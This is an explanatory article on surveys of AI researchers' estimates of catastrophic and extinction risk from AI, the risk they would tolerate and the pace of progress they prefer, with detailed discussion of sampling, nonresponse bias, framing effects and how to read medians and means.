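# How much catastrophic risk AI researchers say is acceptable, and how fast they want AI to advance

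## What surveys of acceptable AI risk and pace measure

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and sometimes about whether AI should advance faster or slower. A few have also asked how large a risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for AI's potential benefits. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its results often appear in journalism and policy debate, usually in shortened form.

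The claim that most AI researchers want a slowdown can't be checked unless it specifies who answered, when, and what they were asked. It is false for the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, researchers were asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current speed, and slightly more chose something faster.

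The published ESPAI figures reflect researchers' views in the autumn of 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, announced in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that another round took place in 2024, with results still to come.

The wording of a question also affects what a survey measures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI professionals when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists). The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Someone who picks "eventually, but not soon" may want today's companies to slow down, or may think AGI is far off at the current pace and be content with that.

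Surveys also differ in whom they sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question about AI-caused extinction or disempowerment adapted from ESPAI. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. The gap has several possible causes, since the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Reporting the Harvard figure as what experts think would overstate the researchers' median answer by about a factor of ten.

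### Risk estimate, risk tolerance and preferred pace

A *risk estimate* is a respondent's forecast of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the respondent would still accept continuing AI development. It expresses what trade-offs the respondent is willing to make, so later events cannot prove it wrong as they could a forecast. *Preferred pace* is whether the respondent wants AI progress to be faster, unchanged, slower, paused or stopped.

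An older case shows the difference between estimating a risk and deciding how much risk is acceptable. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. To make that decision, Compton needed both the estimate and the highest risk he would accept.

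In regulation, that line is called a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a plain statement of how much risk would be too much. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) The paper's example is a cap on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a cap limits the risk that one system adds, whereas a survey respondent's tolerance usually covers AI development as a whole and is not binding.

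Suppose a researcher, Marta, puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 5%. If the most she would tolerate is 1%, she considers the risk too high. She might still leave the pace alone and ask for stricter safety rules if she believes a slowdown would only hand the lead to more careless developers. If she would tolerate 10% because she expects a great deal from AI in medicine, she would accept the 5% risk and go ahead. But she could still prefer a slower pace if she thought a few more years of safety research would cut the risk to 2% and little would be lost by waiting.

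We also couldn't infer Marta's estimate from knowing only that she wants slower progress, since her reasons might have nothing to do with extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers to name their biggest worry, and the answers included job losses, misinformation and privacy.

Linking a person's risk estimate to a preferred pace requires knowing how much they think speed changes the risk, and most surveys don't include that question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer. In mid-2026, the institute had its forecasters consider specific scenarios of AI progress when they estimated the risks, to isolate part of the danger that comes specifically from fast progress. An estimate of how much fast progress adds to the risk is more useful for an argument about pace than one overall probability.

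These are all stated views, and people's conduct can seem to contradict them. In the summer of 2026, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling on the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their jobs at those companies are weak evidence that they did not much want a slowdown. A person can want everyone to slow down but see no point in stopping alone, because one engineer's resignation barely changes the global speed of AI, while a rule that binds every company could change it a good deal. Grace and colleagues built the same distinction into their pace question by telling respondents to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally.

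Still, conduct shows what people will give up for their views, whereas answering a survey requires no sacrifice. The letter also falls short of a survey because its signatures don't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Grace and colleagues described catastrophe in two ways. In one question, they told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another, they asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over what happens to them. Here, *extinction-level outcome* means either extinction or permanent disempowerment.

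Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined catastrophe differently, as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and asked separately about extinction over 50 years. Ten million is about one in 800 people now alive. An engineered pandemic could kill that many without ending civilisation. A gradual loss of human control that killed no one would not meet this definition, but it would count as extinction-level for Grace and colleagues, so neither category contains the other. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" over five years in each of 24 areas of risk. Those areas include discrimination and fraud as well as AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and a catastrophe in them need not come close to extinction.

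How severe an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe matters even more for questions about acceptable risk than for estimates of risk. A 5% chance of 10 million deaths is an expected loss of 500,000 lives, while a 5% chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of about 400 million, not counting future generations. A respondent could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, yet a headline about "a 5% risk of catastrophe" would cover both.

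Some respondents dislike questions of this kind altogether. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in ESPAI and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. A question about total probability has to leave the mechanism open, and Grace and colleagues did give some respondents a narrower version, confined to disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI. But van Erven's objection does limit what the answers can be used for, because two people who both write 5% may have in mind different disasters that call for different policies.

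### Reading the figures

The *median* is the middle answer when all answers are sorted by size, and the *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, so a few very high answers can pull the mean far above what a typical respondent believes.

The *response rate* is the share of invited people who took part, which was 15% in the 2023 ESPAI. A low rate skews the results only if those who answered hold different opinions from those who did not. This error is called nonresponse bias.

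A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance. In 2023, the combined forecast of ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues note that the two sets of questions differed in other small ways, so wording may not explain the whole 69-year gap. But since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see what else could explain most of it.

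### The main surveys

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 round. Both rounds went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe three surveys that avoid probabilities: one of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, and one of "AI experts" by the Pew Research Center.

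| Survey | Year | Respondents | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Risk estimate |
| ESPAI 2022, AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Risk estimate |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | Risk estimate, preferred pace |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | None of the three; worries, and the balance of risks and benefits |
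| Schuett and colleagues | 2024 | 166 experts | Views on thresholds, which bear on risk tolerance |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 AI academics, industry staff and safety researchers | Preferred pace (when to build AGI), agreement with statements about risk |
| AAAI | Published 2025 | 475 AAAI members | None of the three; research priorities and the prospects for AGI |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | None of the three; perceived risks and benefits |
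| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | None of the three; expected effects on society, regulation |
| MIT | Published 2026 | 272 AI experts | Risk estimate, for each of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Experts and practised forecasters | Risk estimate |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners | Risk estimate, risk tolerance, balance of speed and safety |

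Of these, only Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the same people something close to all three questions, and those people were not AI researchers. Their last question is also an imperfect measure of preferred pace, since a respondent who calls for a "balanced" approach to speed and safety has not said whether the present speed is balanced.

### Whose judgement of acceptable risk should count

Grace and colleagues make a modest case for surveying AI researchers. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are well placed to make educated guesses, though they are not trained forecasters and specialists have often predicted their own subjects badly. In the *FAQ*, Grace adds that people have often assumed nobody in the field worries about extinction. If true, this would be a good reason for the public to relax, but only researchers' own answers can test it. She also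 points out that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is deciding.

O'Donovan and colleagues reject the idea that researchers have special knowledge of the future. They cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step away, and they argue that asking for a single probability hides this uncertainty. They also distrust assessments from anyone with a financial or political stake. These arguments seem a good reason to be cautious about researchers' estimates, but they are a weaker reason to ask someone else instead, because they don't show that any other group would guess better.

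Even a perfect forecaster, though, would have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. A structural engineer can tell a town how likely its dam is to fail, but whether the town should live under it depends on what the residents gain from the dam and what they stand to lose, which engineering training can't settle for them. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, while a good part of the salaries and prestige goes to the people who build AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how high a risk of catastrophe *society* should accept in exchange for AI leadership and the wealth and strategic advantage that come with it. That question has a similar imbalance, because leadership benefits one country while ten million deaths could extend beyond its borders. A respondent might also accept a risk for themselves that they would refuse to impose on strangers.

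The level of risk that researchers call acceptable reflects both their technical expectations and their moral judgments. How much risk is worth bearing depends partly on what AI will deliver and how soon, which researchers know more about than most people. A single percentage cannot separate these expectations from the moral judgments. A survey could isolate the moral judgments by stating the benefits and the probability of catastrophe and asking whether to proceed, but members of the public could answer that question just as well as researchers.

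Researchers' own risk tolerances are still useful because they help predict whether the people who build these systems would support limits on them or refuse certain work. Preferred pace also mixes questions of expertise with questions of values. Researchers have relevant expertise on whether slower progress would give safety work time to catch up, but their views on how long sick people should wait for a treatment delayed by slower progress carry no more weight than anyone else's.

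## Choosing which experts to ask and checking who answered

A survey can only include people its organisers can list and reach. Survey researchers call this list the *sampling frame*, and no available frame covers everyone with relevant knowledge of AI.

Surveys usually ask authors at AI conferences, because the conferences publish their names and the papers often include an email address. Anyone can rebuild such a list, which makes it hard for organisers to favour people who share their opinions. These authors are active researchers, and many are fairly new. The median respondent to the 2023 ESPAI had worked in their main area of AI for five years, according to Grace and colleagues. The list leaves out engineers who build products and never publish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that these surveys may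 overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, presumably because people who think AI is a dead end work on something else. It's unclear how this affects answers about risk, since someone who expects very powerful AI may expect both larger benefits and larger dangers.

A professional society such as AAAI also has a list, which can include teachers and practitioners who no longer publish. But membership is voluntary and a poor guide to who works on the most advanced systems, so the 475 members in the AAAI survey represent the discipline better than they represent the leading AI companies.

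A survey meant to predict what those companies will do needs to reach their employees, who are hard to sample because no public list of them exists. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. The academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive AI growth than the company researchers, so a mostly academic sample can misrepresent the views of company researchers. Seventeen interviewees also expected companies or governments to reserve more of their best research-capable systems for internal use. If they are right, surveys of published authors will reach fewer of the people who have used the most capable systems.

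Twenty of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' interviews named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops, several of them on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. This selection makes the interviews a poor basis for estimating what share of AI researchers hold that view, though they are still useful for understanding the participants' reasons.

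Safety specialists know the arguments about catastrophe best, but they often chose the work because they were concerned about catastrophe. Who counts as a specialist also depends on who sends the invitations. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* drew its respondents from a summit on "existential security", and a commenter pointed out that AI ethicists were unlikely to attend an event with that name.

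Policy and security professionals know how governments handle threats, but few could judge whether a particular safety technique works. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sought people with experience in areas such as intelligence analysis, military planning and biological weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of the MIT panel, in which 272 experts went through three rounds of a Delphi study. Participants in this kind of study usually see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. The method can produce better-considered judgements, but it can't show what share of any profession holds a view.

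### How ESPAI drew its sample

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 didn't work, which left 18,459. When the survey closed on 24 October, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

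The organisers wanted answers from people with no strong feelings about AI risk, so they tested payment by offering $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the organisers then offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention extinction or any other risk. But it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey covered risk.

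People could also leave after seeing the questions, and another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing. According to AI Impacts, extinction first came up on the third page, so many of them had probably left before reaching it. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Most questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers because the organisers showed each one to a random subset of respondents. This makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them.

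Bias from people never opening the survey is harder to detect. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Grace and colleagues write in the abstract that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate these differences.

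Only about one in ten of the researchers were women. Even if women and men differed by 20 percentage points in their support for slower progress, the shortage of women among respondents would change overall support by less than one point. The shortage of industry researchers could matter more, although their median estimate of extinction-level risk matched that of academics. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates than others, so the published risk figures are probably slightly too low.

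A survey from 2019 had a similar skew. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that their respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it). Here is how the response rates compare:

| Survey | Whom the organisers contacted | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
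|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | Authors, workshop participants and personal contacts | 182 | 25 | 14% |

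The response rates are so similar that we can't tell much from them about which survey is best, and the makeup of the contact lists matters more. Field combined conference authors with about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and the members of a safety fellowship, so the 111 respondents don't represent any one population. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted had already taken part in the 2016 ESPAI, and people who have answered one survey are probably more willing to answer another.

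The 2023 ESPAI had over a thousand more respondents than the 2024 round, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

### The dispute over who answered

In early 2024, Scientific American gathered objections to the 2023 round from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. How they responded to the invitation is some evidence about nonresponse. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven answered but later regretted it, and he also worried that vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

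Refusals like Dietterich's can bias a survey's results because they follow from the person's opinions. Mitchell's didn't, but she suspected that busy people skip surveys and leave junior colleagues to answer them. The citation figures support her suspicion, but it is less clear whether this changes the results. Grace and colleagues say seniority had little effect, and the citation data support this. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. But among those with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%, ten points lower than for all respondents, though this group may be too small to change the total much.

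Mitchell also objected that the six venues left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI and ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix that, because people who published only at the omitted conferences were never invited. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two. But all six venues are technical, so this is weak evidence about what ethics researchers think.

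AI Impacts had received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Some researchers suspected that this outlook had shaped the survey. In its October 2025 reply, AI Impacts says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias to please a donor.

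This is a good answer to the charge of rigging the results, but a weaker one to the worry about outlook, because researchers who sincerely share a funder's concerns may choose questions that reflect them without feeling any pressure. Reading the questionnaire, which AI Impacts publishes, is a better test than tracing the funding. The same goes for the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

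On nonresponse, AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part than others, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted slower progress, removing them would lower the share of respondents who wanted this from about 35% to 27%.

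People's opinions can also lead them to decline a survey. In 2024, AI Impacts invited nonrespondents to say why they had declined. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that such people make up as much as 10% of nonrespondents. Even if they did, and all of them opposed a slowdown, the share favoring one would fall only from 35% to about 32%, assuming the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents.

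AI Impacts' strongest evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of strong views. Their median estimate of extinction-level risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so it is hard to believe that people who were already very worried about AI produced that figure.

The comparison with people who had thought more is hard to interpret because two tables in the journal appendix seem to conflict. In one, 71% of those who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In the other, the median answer to the same question among people who had "thought more" is 5%. If 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median can't be 5%. Either the tables group respondents differently or one contains an error.

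So many people wrote 5% that a sizeable group of respondents could be removed without changing the median. The share who want slower progress doesn't have that stability, and it will change if people's willingness to answer is related to their opinion about pace.

### How far nonresponse could move the pace result

Before rounding, 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress. Suppose that people who wanted slower progress were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, with response rates of 24% and 12%. Every 1,000 answers would then represent about 1,446 invited researchers who wanted slower progress (347 ÷ 0.24) and 5,442 who didn't (653 ÷ 0.12). The true share who wanted slower progress would be 1,446 out of 6,888, or 21%.

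If people who wanted slower progress were half as likely to answer as everyone else (10% versus 20%), the same calculation puts them at 3,470 out of 6,735, or 52%. Both scenarios fit an overall response rate of about 15%, so that rate can't show which is closer to the truth.

In general, let *s* be the share in the survey and *k* the number of times likelier that group was to answer than everyone else. The true share is:

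*s* ÷ (*s* + *k* × (1 − *s*))

| How likely people who want slower progress were to answer, compared with others | True share who want slower progress |
|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 15% |
| 2 times | 21% |
| 1.5 times | 26% |
| Equally likely | 35% |
| Two-thirds as likely | 44% |
| Half as likely | 52% |

Without an assumption about *k*, the survey results are consistent with a true share wanting slower progress of anywhere from 5%, if none of the nonrespondents want it, to 90%, if all of them do. Any narrower estimate depends on which values of *k* are plausible.

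Two commenters argued about this under AI Impacts' announcement of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One, who had run surveys, thought a 15% response rate was too low to support conclusions about AI researchers in general, and noted that leading medical journals usually want at least 60%. The other calculated that if researchers worried about extinction were three times as likely to answer, the true share who gave it a probability of at least 10% would be about 20%, not the roughly 40% found in the survey. But the vague invitation gave people little reason to let their opinions decide whether they answered, and the largest demographic differences in response rates were only about 1.5-fold. The second commenter guessed that the true figure could be 30% or 50%.

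I think the evidence favors the second commenter, though the demographic comparison is only a rough guide. It uses job type and seniority because they are easy to look up, but nobody has measured how response rates varied with opinion. Under the same 1.5-fold assumption, between 26% and 44% of the invited researchers wanted slower progress. For a majority to have wanted it, researchers who favored slower progress would have to have been only about 53% as likely to answer as everyone else. That is possible, but neither the critics nor AI Impacts has offered evidence of a gap that large in that direction.

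AI Impacts suggests offering some invitees much more money and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. That would give better evidence, but the money may not attract more respondents. In the forum discussion, Katja Grace reported that a $100 offer in 2022 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

### Checks to make on a new survey

- Find out who received an invitation and how they got onto the list. If organisers spread a link through social media or personal networks, there may be no meaningful response rate at all.
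- Work out what the response rate counts. The 2023 ESPAI's 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work, and with those included it would be 14%. AI Impacts reports a 4% response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and says they apparently excluded 20% of completed responses. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, so its account is worth checking against the original.
- Read the invitation as well as the questions. An invitation that mentions extinction or a pause gives people with strong views a reason to answer.
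- Count the people in any subgroup before comparing it with another. Safety researchers were 9.3% of the respondents in Field, which is about ten people. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so the comparison probably rests on seven.
- For any claim about a majority, divide the reported share by the remainder. The result is the value of *k* at which the true share would be exactly half. A reported 60% gives 1.5, so the majority would disappear if supporters had been one and a half times as likely to answer. A reported 80% gives 4, which would take a much stronger bias to undo.
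- See whether the organisers have released individual answers. Grace and colleagues have, in anonymised form, so anyone can test whether the people who had barely thought about advanced AI also gave the same answers about pace.

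## Asking respondents for their own estimate of the risk

Knowing that a researcher would tolerate a 5% risk isn't enough to tell whether they want AI development to continue. If they think the actual risk is 1%, they can accept continued development, but if they think it is 30%, their answer implies that development should halt.

Answers about pace also can't tell us how much risk a respondent expects. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but we can't tell from that share how many of them feared a catastrophe. Answers to ESPAI's main extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, so a published average can't stand in for an individual's estimate, and each respondent has to supply their own.

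### ESPAI's four risk questions

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent two questions about very bad outcomes. Nearly everyone answered the general one, which assumed that machines will one day outperform people at every task. To answer it, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each person also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of an extinction-level outcome (human extinction or permanent disempowerment). The questions differed in the cause and the deadline.

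| Question | Cause | Deadline | 2022 (answers; median; mean) | 2023 (answers; median; mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Machines better than people at every task | None | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |
| Basic extinction | "future AI advances" | None | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
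| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general question, and between 41% and 51% did so on the extinction questions. The 51% must come from the loss-of-control question, the only one with a median as high as 10%. Grace and colleagues at one point describe these respondents as giving a "greater than 10%" chance, which can't be right, because no more than half of the answers can be above a median of exactly 10%. The error matters because people favour round numbers, so many respondents may have answered exactly 10%.

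### How the wording changed the answers

Loss of human control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control question should have produced lower answers than the basic one. The answers were higher in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (roughly the gap chance alone would typically produce between two random groups), so chance is an unlikely explanation. People often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer event that includes it, perhaps because the story is easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Naming a mechanism would address Tim van Erven's complaint about ESPAI, but it may also raise the estimates.

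The general question had a mean answer of 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the extinction questions. This is surprising, because the general question covers any outcome as bad as extinction and assumes that extremely capable machines will arrive, both of which should raise the probability. The same people answered both kinds of question, so a difference between samples can't explain much of the gap. The extinction questions also count disasters caused by less capable AI, but the format seems a likelier explanation. The general question has respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so they see how much is left for the good ones, which they don't see when they consider extinction by itself.

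The 100-year deadline made little difference. The mean estimate was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Either most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or respondents paid little attention to the deadline.

Comparing years is also risky, because a fall on one question may not mean that researchers have become less worried. On the general question, the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the means on the two repeated extinction questions moved by about a point or less, in opposite directions. The 2022 groups were too small to reliably detect a change of two or three points, though a five-point fall on both questions would probably have shown up.

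### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The mean answer to the basic extinction question is more than three times the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in 20 therefore answered 70% or higher, which adds at least 3.5 percentage points to the mean, and nobody can answer below 0% to offset this.

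Both figures are correct, but the median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean is a better input to a decision that gives every researcher's judgement equal weight, because an answer of 70% raises it more than an answer of 6%. A headline that gives only one should at least label it as the median or the mean.

Researchers who give a high risk estimate can still be optimistic about AI overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher's estimate of the danger is therefore a poor guide to how much benefit they expect, which they also have to weigh when deciding what risk to accept.

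### Estimates since 2023

ESPAI's published answers date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. More recent surveys have also produced estimates, but they asked different people about different events.

Some of the highest estimates come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their answers. In February 2026, they gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

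The difference between ESPAI's 5% and this survey's 25% doesn't show that experts have become more worried, because the two surveys sampled different populations. Showing a trend would require at least two measurements of the same population. The attendees surveyed here are safety specialists, often drawn to the work by concern about catastrophe. The lowest answer any of the 59 gave was 5%, which is the median in ESPAI. Even within ESPAI, the median on the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

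The question also differs from ESPAI's extinction questions in that it has a deadline of 2100 and doesn't name AI as the cause. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

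The Forecasting Research Institute has more useful recent figures from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it questions repeatedly in "waves". In Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They did so for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

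| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel's estimate for the same event rises 125-fold from the top left to the bottom right of the table. Quoting "10%" from this survey without the year and the scenario leaves out most of the information.

People who agree on the risk in each scenario can still give different overall estimates. Suppose two panel members both accept the 2100 figures and treat the two scenarios as the only possibilities. One gives rapid progress a 25% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The other gives it a 75% chance, so his is 8%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but readers couldn't tell that from the overall estimates alone.

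The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from *any* cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. Under slow progress, experts attributed only about 30% of the total risk to AI. Omitting the cause from a question, as the organisers of the safety leaders' survey did, can therefore considerably change what it measures.

LEAP's experts also come from a different population than ESPAI's respondents. In *Wave 2* (2025), they were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The catastrophe LEAP asks about must involve mass death, which ESPAI's extinction questions don't require.

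Experts' estimates are much higher when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 62% for 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* set its threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. Its panel of experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that threshold within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The paper cautions that these figures summarise belief, and that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

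These numbers are compatible with LEAP's estimate of 1% or less for 2030, because a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, whereas LEAP's larger catastrophe involves more than 800 million deaths.

### How the response format affects small probabilities

Most people have little practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI in different formats. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

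Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar might happen with AI researchers. But they argue that researchers' expertise and training with numbers may protect them, and that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so further examples probably wouldn't lower the estimates radically. The second argument is weak because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper. Giving half of a sample of researchers the version with example odds would settle the question better than either argument.

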